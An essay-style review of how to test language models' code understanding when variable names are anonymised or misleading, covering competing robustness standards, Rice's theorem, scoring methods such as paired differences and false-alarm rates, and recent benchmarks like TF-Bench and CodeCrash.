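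Gardner, Merrill and colleagues (2021) take a stricter view in *Competency Problems*. They consider tasks in which no single feature should be informative about the answer on its own. For example, the word "amazing" alone shouldn't indicate whether a film review is positive, because the writer may have put "not" before it or may be sarcastic. Formally, *p*(*y* | *x_i*) should be 0.5 for a yes-or-no answer *y* and any one feature *x_i*. They argue that every correlation between a single feature and the answer in such a task is spurious.

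A test of code understanding could follow this principle by having only half the functions called `smallest` return the smallest element. The name would then be useless, and a model would have to read the loop. The principle also means that a `<` in the loop shouldn't reveal the answer on its own, because `n < best` and `best < n` have opposite effects there. The principle is a good guide to designing a test, but it treats the name and the sign alike, although only the sign affects what the function returns.

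Eisenstein (2022), in *Informativeness and Invariance*, replies to Gardner and colleagues by separating two properties. A feature is informative if it is correlated with the answer. The answer is invariant to a feature if changing the feature doesn't change the answer. Neither property implies the other. A function's name is informative about its output because the author's purpose usually shapes both the name and the code, but renaming the function doesn't change the output. Conversely, if `<` appears equally often in functions that find the smallest element and functions that find the largest, it's uninformative on its own, but reversing it in any one of them changes the result.

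Eisenstein concludes that correlations alone can't show which features are a threat, and that identifying them requires knowledge of the subject. For code, that means knowing that renaming doesn't change behaviour. But this alone doesn't show that a reader should ignore names. Renaming `largest` to `smallest` doesn't change what the original author meant either, yet names are still useful evidence of intent.

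Joshi, Pan and He (2022), in *Are All Spurious Features in Natural Language Alike?*, distinguish two kinds of feature that researchers had grouped together. Irrelevant features, such as the punctuation in a film review, are neither necessary nor sufficient for the answer, so a good model should ignore them. Others matter, but their effect depends on context. Even an ideal reader has to use the word "not" to understand "not amazing", since removing it reverses the judgment, but the word isn't sufficient to make a review negative.

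Changing a comparison sign can change the output of a complete program, but renaming an ordinary variable doesn't. Other names can affect the result. In a fragment that calls `to_cents`, the name determines which function runs, so replacing it with the name of another function can change the result. A variable name like `smallest` can also change what a sensible reader would conclude the author meant, though the name alone doesn't settle the question.

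This classification describes an ideal reader, who always traces correctly. For a weaker reader, a name that is irrelevant in this sense is still worth trusting if *r* is greater than *t*.

Joshi, Pan and He use their distinction to help explain why methods for reducing a model's reliance on a feature give different results for different features. The distinction may also explain why models that Shen and colleagues trained on anonymous names became worse at summarizing ordinary code. A summary describes what code is for, so the training had taught the models not to rely on evidence that the task needed.

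## What standard of understanding should a robustness test apply?

A robustness test compares a model's answers before and after a change that leaves a program's behaviour the same. To judge whether the model passes, researchers have to decide how a reader who understands the program would answer each time. They disagree about this, partly because they mean different things by understanding a program.

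### What it means to understand a program

The least demanding standard of understanding is the ability to predict what a program does. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska (2025), in *Are Large Language Models Robust in Understanding Code Against Semantics-Preserving Mutations?*, tested nine models on output prediction because they think success at this task correlates strongly with understanding and because the answers are easy to check. But a model can predict the right output through flawed reasoning. Experts who didn't know which model they were judging read the explanations behind the correct answers on LiveCodeBench. They found flawed reasoning behind 55.1% of the correct answers from Llama 3.2, a small model, compared with 0.2% for both GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3. An explanation may not reflect how a model reached its answer, but the weaker models' scores probably overstated their ability even before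 anyone changed the names in the code.

In a more demanding sense, understanding a program means being able to explain what it is for. He, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Program Semantics Reasoning with Type Inference in System F*, distinguish "program semantics", the behaviour that a compiler deals with, from "cognitive semantics", a programmer's understanding, which depends considerably on names and comments. Someone who can follow every step of a tax calculation without realising that it concerns tax understands only the program semantics.

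*Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* classifies models' errors using Carsten Schulte's Block Model, which divides understanding into four levels: individual elements of the language, blocks of code, the relations between blocks, and the program's overall algorithm and purpose. A robustness test should treat algorithm and purpose separately, because the code determines the algorithm but not the purpose.

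Naur (1985), in *Programming as Theory Building*, sets an even higher standard. He argues that programmers build a theory of how a program will deal with some part of the world, and that this theory matters more than the program's text. He takes his sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle, for whom having a theory means being able to do something well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it. Someone who holds a program's theory can explain how each part relates to the world and why it is the way it is, and can respond constructively to requests for the program to do something new.

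Suppose `largest` belongs to an auction program. Someone who holds the theory knows that the list contains bids, why the function can assume there is at least one, and what to change if the auction house decides the winner should pay the second-highest bid.

Naur's evidence comes from experience with large programs, his own or that of people he had spoken to. In one case, a group of programmers extended a compiler that another group had written. They had its full program text, extensive documentation and the original group's advice, but they repeatedly proposed additions that would have ruined the design. The documentation discussed at length the facilities they could have used instead. The original programmers saw the problem instantly. Naur concludes that text and documentation can't fully convey a program's theory.

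A few anecdotes can't establish Naur's view in general. But if he is right, a test that uses only one short function can't show whether a model could hold the theory of a whole program, whatever names the function contains. At most, such a test can measure whether the model predicts the function's behaviour and recognises its purpose.

### The same answer under every name

*Strict invariance* requires a model to give the same answer after every alpha-renaming. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska adopt this standard, writing that a truly robust model would show minimal variation in performance across equivalent versions of a program. Miceli-Barone and colleagues come close to it. Le and colleagues at first apply it even to a program's purpose, writing that a model that truly understands a program's intent should behave the same when the names change. Later in the paper, they expect stability only when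 models predict output.

The best argument for strict invariance is that it makes some errors easy to detect. If a model predicts different outputs for the same function when it is named `largest` and when it is named `smallest`, at least one prediction must be wrong. The tester can tell this without knowing the right answer or how often programmers choose false names.

But invariance isn't sufficient for understanding. A compiler turns `largest`, `f0` and `smallest` into equivalent instructions, but it can't determine whether the function picks the winner of an auction or the hottest day of the year. A developer can also make any model perfectly invariant without making it better at reading code, by automatically replacing all the names with `v0`, `v1` and so on, in order of appearance, before the model receives the code. The model then gets the same input for every renamed version of a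 function, so it treats them all alike, even if its answers are wrong. It also can't detect a false name, because the original names have been removed.

A reader who always predicts a program's behaviour correctly must be invariant to names, because the correct prediction is the same whatever the names are. But a reader can be competent without being invariant, since competent people also make mistakes when names mislead them.

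Even an ideal reader's answers about a program's purpose could change when its names change, because names are evidence of what the author wanted. The main weakness of requiring strict invariance on every question is that it penalises readers for using that evidence.

### As robust as people

A *human parity* standard allows a model to lose as much accuracy as people do. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* implies something like this when it proposes that obfuscated code could serve as a principled benchmark for human-like reasoning if models and people have trouble with the same code. The strongest reason to adopt the standard is that it is realistic. No reader of code is perfect, so a company that wants a model to take over some of a programmer's code reading needs to know whether the model would do worse than the programmer.

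It is hard to measure how much accuracy people lose when names are misleading. The students' accuracy dropped slightly, but their data are also compatible with a drop of about 14 points. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's loss of 12 points on the same functions is between those two figures, so we can't tell from this experiment whether the model meets the standard. Results might also differ for professional programmers or for students who could run the code.

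A standard based only on how much accuracy falls also favours readers whose accuracy is already low. Misleading names lowered Qwen3-0.6B's accuracy by just 0.2 points, far less than the students', because it got about 95% of the answers wrong whatever the names were. A parity test therefore has to compare accuracy on each version of the code as well as the change between versions. Even then, parity may not be enough, because if people often miss a false name that hides an attack, a model that misses it equally often doesn't protect them.

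### Where the code settles the answer

Under a *task-relative* standard, a model's answers must stay the same when names change only if the code alone determines those answers. Le and colleagues arrive at a similar standard, and Shen and colleagues apply it in their test of variable types. The standard is appealing because it allows names to affect answers exactly where they can carry information that the code lacks.

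He and colleagues built a whole benchmark, TF-Bench, from questions of this kind. It uses the programming language Haskell, in which a function's type states what kind of value it takes and what kind it returns. The model sees a function without its type, along with the types of everything the function calls. A simplified example asks for the type of `odd`, first with ordinary names and then with anonymous ones:

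```haskell
even :: Int -> Bool
not  :: Bool -> Bool
odd n = not (even n)

f1 :: T1 -> T2
f2 :: T2 -> T2
f3 f4 = f2 (f1 f4)
```

The first line means that `even` takes a whole number and returns true or false. Since `odd` passes its input to `even` and returns the result of `not`, its type is `Int -> Bool`. The same reasoning gives `T1 -> T2` for `f3`, even without knowing what `T1` stands for.

The benchmark contains 188 such tasks from Haskell's standard library. When He and colleagues removed the names, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 90.42% to 55.85%, which was still the highest of any model tested without them. The supplied types still determined every answer, so missing information can't explain the drop. But the library is old and public, so the models may have memorised the original types, and renaming would have made those memories harder to use. All the models date from 2025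 or earlier, and later ones may do much better.

Shen and colleagues found almost no effect of names on type questions, but they changed one variable at a time. He and colleagues replaced operators and built-in types, such as `+`, `Int` and `Bool`, as well as the names programmers choose, so their changes also removed much of the language the model had learned.

The task-relative standard has two weaknesses. It sets no rule for using names when the code doesn't determine the answer, so a model could accept every false name in those cases and still pass. When the code does determine the answer, a model that gives the right output for `smallest` passes even if it doesn't mention that the name is wrong.

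### What no reader can work out

A complete program determines the answer to every question about its behaviour, but a reader may have no way of finding that answer. The mathematician Henry Gordon Rice proved this in a theorem published in 1953. *Rice's theorem* covers properties that depend only on a program's behaviour, such as returning the largest element of every non-empty list. If some programs have such a property and others don't, no algorithm can decide correctly, for every program, whether it has the property.

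The running example shows why. Let `mystery` stand for any computation that takes no input and doesn't affect the rest of the program.

```python
def candidate(numbers):
    mystery()
    return largest(numbers)
```

`candidate` returns the largest element of every non-empty list if `mystery` eventually finishes, and never returns anything if `mystery` runs forever. An algorithm that could always tell whether a function returns the largest element could therefore tell whether any given computation finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do that.

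The theorem rules out a single method that works for all programs, though it is still possible to prove that `largest` works. Language models run as algorithms, so the limit applies to them, and nobody has shown that people can escape it. A test that required a model to settle every question about what arbitrary programs do would therefore be unfair.

A test can fairly ask what a program returns for a particular input if the program finishes in a manageable number of steps and doesn't depend on chance, the time of day or missing files. The tester can then run the program and record the result, and a reader without an interpreter can reach the same result by following its steps. A loop that repeats a million times finishes, but it has too many steps to follow this way. The second set of functions in *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* meets most of these conditions. The functions are self-contained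 and give the same result every time, and each keeps the same input across all its versions.

The same limit affects test writers, since no algorithm can always tell whether two programs behave alike. *A semantic mutation metric for metamorphic relation adequacy in scientific computing programs* (2026) deals with this by comparing programs on a limited number of samples. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska accept a rewritten program if it passes the original's tests, which is enough for questions about the tested inputs but doesn't prove that the programs always agree. Alpha-renaming is easier to verify. Shen and colleagues, for example, check that the two versions have the same grammatical structure apart from the names.

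### Weighing names and reporting conflicts

Under a standard of calibrated reliance, a model should weigh names by their reliability and report conflicts between names and code. Shen and colleagues suggest a similar standard when they write that the relevant question is how readers revise their conclusions when a useful cue conflicts with other evidence. A test that applies this standard can give a model credit both for using a true name and for not being misled by a false one.

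The weakness of this standard is that a tester has to know how much weight a model should give names and comments. The right weight varies between projects, and a model can't determine from a single function whether it comes from a well-maintained library or a test full of deliberately misleading names.

Reporting conflicts between names and code partly avoids this problem. Even without information about how reliable a project's names are, a model can detect that a function called `smallest` contains a loop for finding the largest element. If the model reports the conflict, a user who knows the project can decide whether to believe the name or the code.

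A model could also signal a conflict between the name and the code by becoming less confident, but this is harder to score than an explicit statement that the two disagree. *Do Machines Struggle Where Humans Do?* measures confidence by the average probability that a model gave to the tokens of its response. On this measure, a model that is sure of the answer but could have phrased it in several ways would seem uncertain.

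### Three versions and two questions

A test on the running example can cover both behaviour and purpose. In separate conversations, the tester shows a model the function with its original names, with anonymous names and with misleading names. Each time, the tester asks what the function returns for a given list and what it is for.

The smallest element of `[4, 9, 2]` is also the last, so an answer of 2 could come from following the false name or from returning the last element. With `[4, 2, 9, 5]`, following the false name gives 2, returning the last element gives 5, skipping the loop gives 4, and tracing the function correctly gives 9.

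| Version | What does it return for `[4, 2, 9, 5]`? | What is it for? |
|---|---|---|
| Original names (`largest`) | 9 | Finding the largest element of a list |
| Anonymous names (`f0`) | 9 | Probably finding the largest element, judging from the loop |
| Misleading names (`smallest`) | 9, although the name and comment suggest 2 | The code finds the largest element, but the name and comment say the smallest, so one or the other is wrong |

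If a model is asked what the misleading version of a function returns, "the sign looks reversed, but as written the function returns 9" is a fully correct answer. If it is asked about the function's purpose, it should leave open whether the code or its names and comments are wrong, unless it has other evidence.

A reader can say almost as much about this function's purpose without the names. When the purpose is less clear from the code alone, as with the line that reserves a seat on a flight, the tester should give full marks for a general description of the version without names.

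The instructions should be the same for all versions and should invite the model to mention anything inconsistent, which a forced-choice test doesn't allow. The test should also include functions named `smallest` that do return the minimum, or a model could do well just by treating that name as suspicious. Using several sets of anonymous names would help show whether the model's errors come from the loss of meaningful names or from the particular replacement strings.

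### Scoring the answers

Four kinds of score are more useful than one overall number, which doesn't show which kind of mistake a model makes. A hypothetical test of 200 programs shows how the four scores work.

The first measure is accuracy on each version of the programs. Suppose the model correctly predicts the output of 180 out of 200 programs with original names (90%), 170 with anonymous names (85%) and 150 with misleading names (75%).

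The paired difference compares the answers program by program. If the model gets *l* programs right only with the original names and *g* programs right only with the misleading ones, then for *n* programs the difference is

*D* = (*g* − *l*) / *n*.

With *l* = 35 and *g* = 5, the difference is −30/200, a drop of 15 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval is

*D* ± 1.96 · √(*g* + *l* − (*g* − *l*)²/*n*) / *n*,

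which gives a drop of between 9 and 21 points.

Reporting *g* and *l* as well as *D* is useful because gains and losses can cancel out. On LiveCodeBench, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found that renaming a variable raised the accuracy of SemCoder, a small model trained on code, from 48.0% to 62.4%. They also found that it got 23.6% of the programs right only after renaming, which implies that it got about 9% right only before. Renaming therefore changed the results on about a third of the programs, though average accuracy rose by only 14 points.

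A robustness score can also mislead if it is a ratio. He and colleagues divide a model's accuracy after renaming by its accuracy before. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was more accurate than OpenAI's o3 both with the original names (90.42% against 81.91%) and without them (55.85% against 52.66%), but o3 got the higher robustness score (64.29 against 61.77) because its accuracy before renaming was lower.

A third score is how much more often the model gives the answer suggested by a false name when it sees that name than when the names are anonymous. If the model gives such answers for 36 of the 200 misleading versions (18%) and 4 of the 200 anonymous ones (2%), the false names account for 16 percentage points.

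The last score is the rate of reported mismatches, which is meaningful only alongside the rate of false alarms on ordinary code. If the model reports 140 of the 200 planted mismatches, it catches 70% of them. If it also claims a mismatch in 10 of the 200 original programs, its false-alarm rate is 5%.

If 2.7% of names are misleading, as estimated for well-kept Java projects, only 28% of the model's warnings would be right. A reviewer might accept this for a short list of important functions but probably not for a whole project.

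### Different standards for different uses

For documentation, the most important scores are how accurately a model describes the purpose of code with its original names and how often it reports that a name doesn't match the code. A team should expect vaguer summaries if the names are removed, but it shouldn't accept a confident summary based on a name that the code contradicts.

Someone looking for bugs needs a model that treats names as evidence of what the code should do, so the model can't be strictly invariant to renaming. The program-repair benchmark *BloomAPR* (2025) shows how a strict standard can cause confusion. At its "Understand" level, systems repair real Java bugs after the researchers rename identifiers. Renaming significantly reduced performance in all 24 comparisons, which covered two repair systems, six models and two kinds of renaming. This drop is evidence of poor understanding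 only if the tests and other material given to a system specify the correct behaviour. Otherwise, the names were legitimate clues to what the repaired code should do.

When a model reviews untrusted code, its answers about the code's behaviour should be close to strictly invariant to names, because an attacker can choose them. Average accuracy is too generous a measure here, since an attacker needs only one set of names that works. Suppose a model is 95% accurate under each of five sets of names. It is right under all five for about 95% of programs if it always fails on the same ones, but for only about 77% if its failures are independent. The tester should therefore report the share of programs that the model gets right under every set. The model should also report false names, since in untrusted code they may be a sign of an attack.

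### When the model may run the code

Whether a test should allow a model to run the code depends on what the tester wants to know. A tester who wants to find out how well a model can read code has to withhold the interpreter, and the result then applies only to reading. Shen and colleagues, whose experiment gave models no other tools or documents, similarly describe that restriction as part of the design and say it isn't evidence that models can't use such help.

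If programmers will use the model with an interpreter, a test of the whole tool should provide one. Predicting the output of `smallest` then becomes nearly trivial, so it is more informative to check whether the model runs the function at all, chooses an input that would expose the false name, and corrects its description after seeing the result. The interpreter does not make the question about purpose any easier.

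Even when a model runs untrusted code in isolation, a harmless result should count only as weak evidence of safety, because a malicious function might act only on a certain date or for a certain user. Rice's theorem implies that no general method can find every such hidden behaviour, so a tester shouldn't penalise a model for answering that it can't guarantee a program is safe.

### Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026

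Several recent benchmarks cover parts of this protocol.

| Benchmark | What it asks about | Changes to names or comments | What the protocol would add |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-Bench | Types of functions | Anonymous names | Misleading names, questions about purpose, credit for reported mismatches |
| ClassEval-Obf | Output | Anonymous, confusable, medical and misleading names | Questions about purpose, credit for reported mismatches |
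| CodeCrash | Output | Anonymous names, false comments, false messages and false hints | Misleading names, questions about purpose, credit for reported mismatches |
| Face/Off | Purpose, unfinished code and types | Near-synonyms, anonymous names and misleading names | Questions about output, credit for reported mismatches |

Face/Off comes closest, because it includes all three naming versions and measures whether wrong answers follow the false names. It also has a separate test in which the code determines the answer. But none of the four gives a model credit for flagging a false name or comment. *TREAT* (2025), which evaluates the reliability of code models more broadly, adopts CodeCrash for its robustness tests, so its output-prediction questions also give no credit for this.

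Le and colleagues, who released the ClassEval-Obf benchmark with their study, recommend reporting scores before and after renaming, along with the uncertainty, and combining renaming with new inputs so that models can't rely on memorised outputs. These are good recommendations, but the benchmark's set of complicated programs is too small to satisfy them well. It has only 37 programs, and most of the differences they report for it are between 3% and 7%, or one to three programs.

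*Foundation Models as Oracles for Refactoring Correctness Detection* (2026) tests whether models still detect the same faulty restructuring of a program after changes such as added comments or an unused variable. The paper limits its conclusions about robustness to the particular changes it tested. It also notes that these changes are mostly inert, so a model that has seen the original program may still recognise it.

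How a test is scored can matter as much as the standard it applies. In Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's study, renaming a variable raised the LiveCodeBench scores of eight of the nine models, including GPT-5.2, but lowered Gemini 3's from 100% to 68.1%. The researchers made up to two renamed versions of each program and counted the distinct programs that a model solved. If a program counted as solved when the model solved either version, the models had an extra chance after renaming, which could explain some of the gains.

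Gemini 3's drop after renaming needs another explanation. Orvalho and Kwiatkowska found that its CRUXEval score fell from 76.8% to 66.2%, which is hard to reconcile with the steady scores Spiess and colleagues reported for Gemini 3 Pro. Even on the original programs, Orvalho and Kwiatkowska's score was more than 22 points lower than Spiess and colleagues', so something other than the names must have affected the scores. Possible causes include the prompt, the model version and the five-minute time limit that Orvalho and Kwiatkowska imposed.
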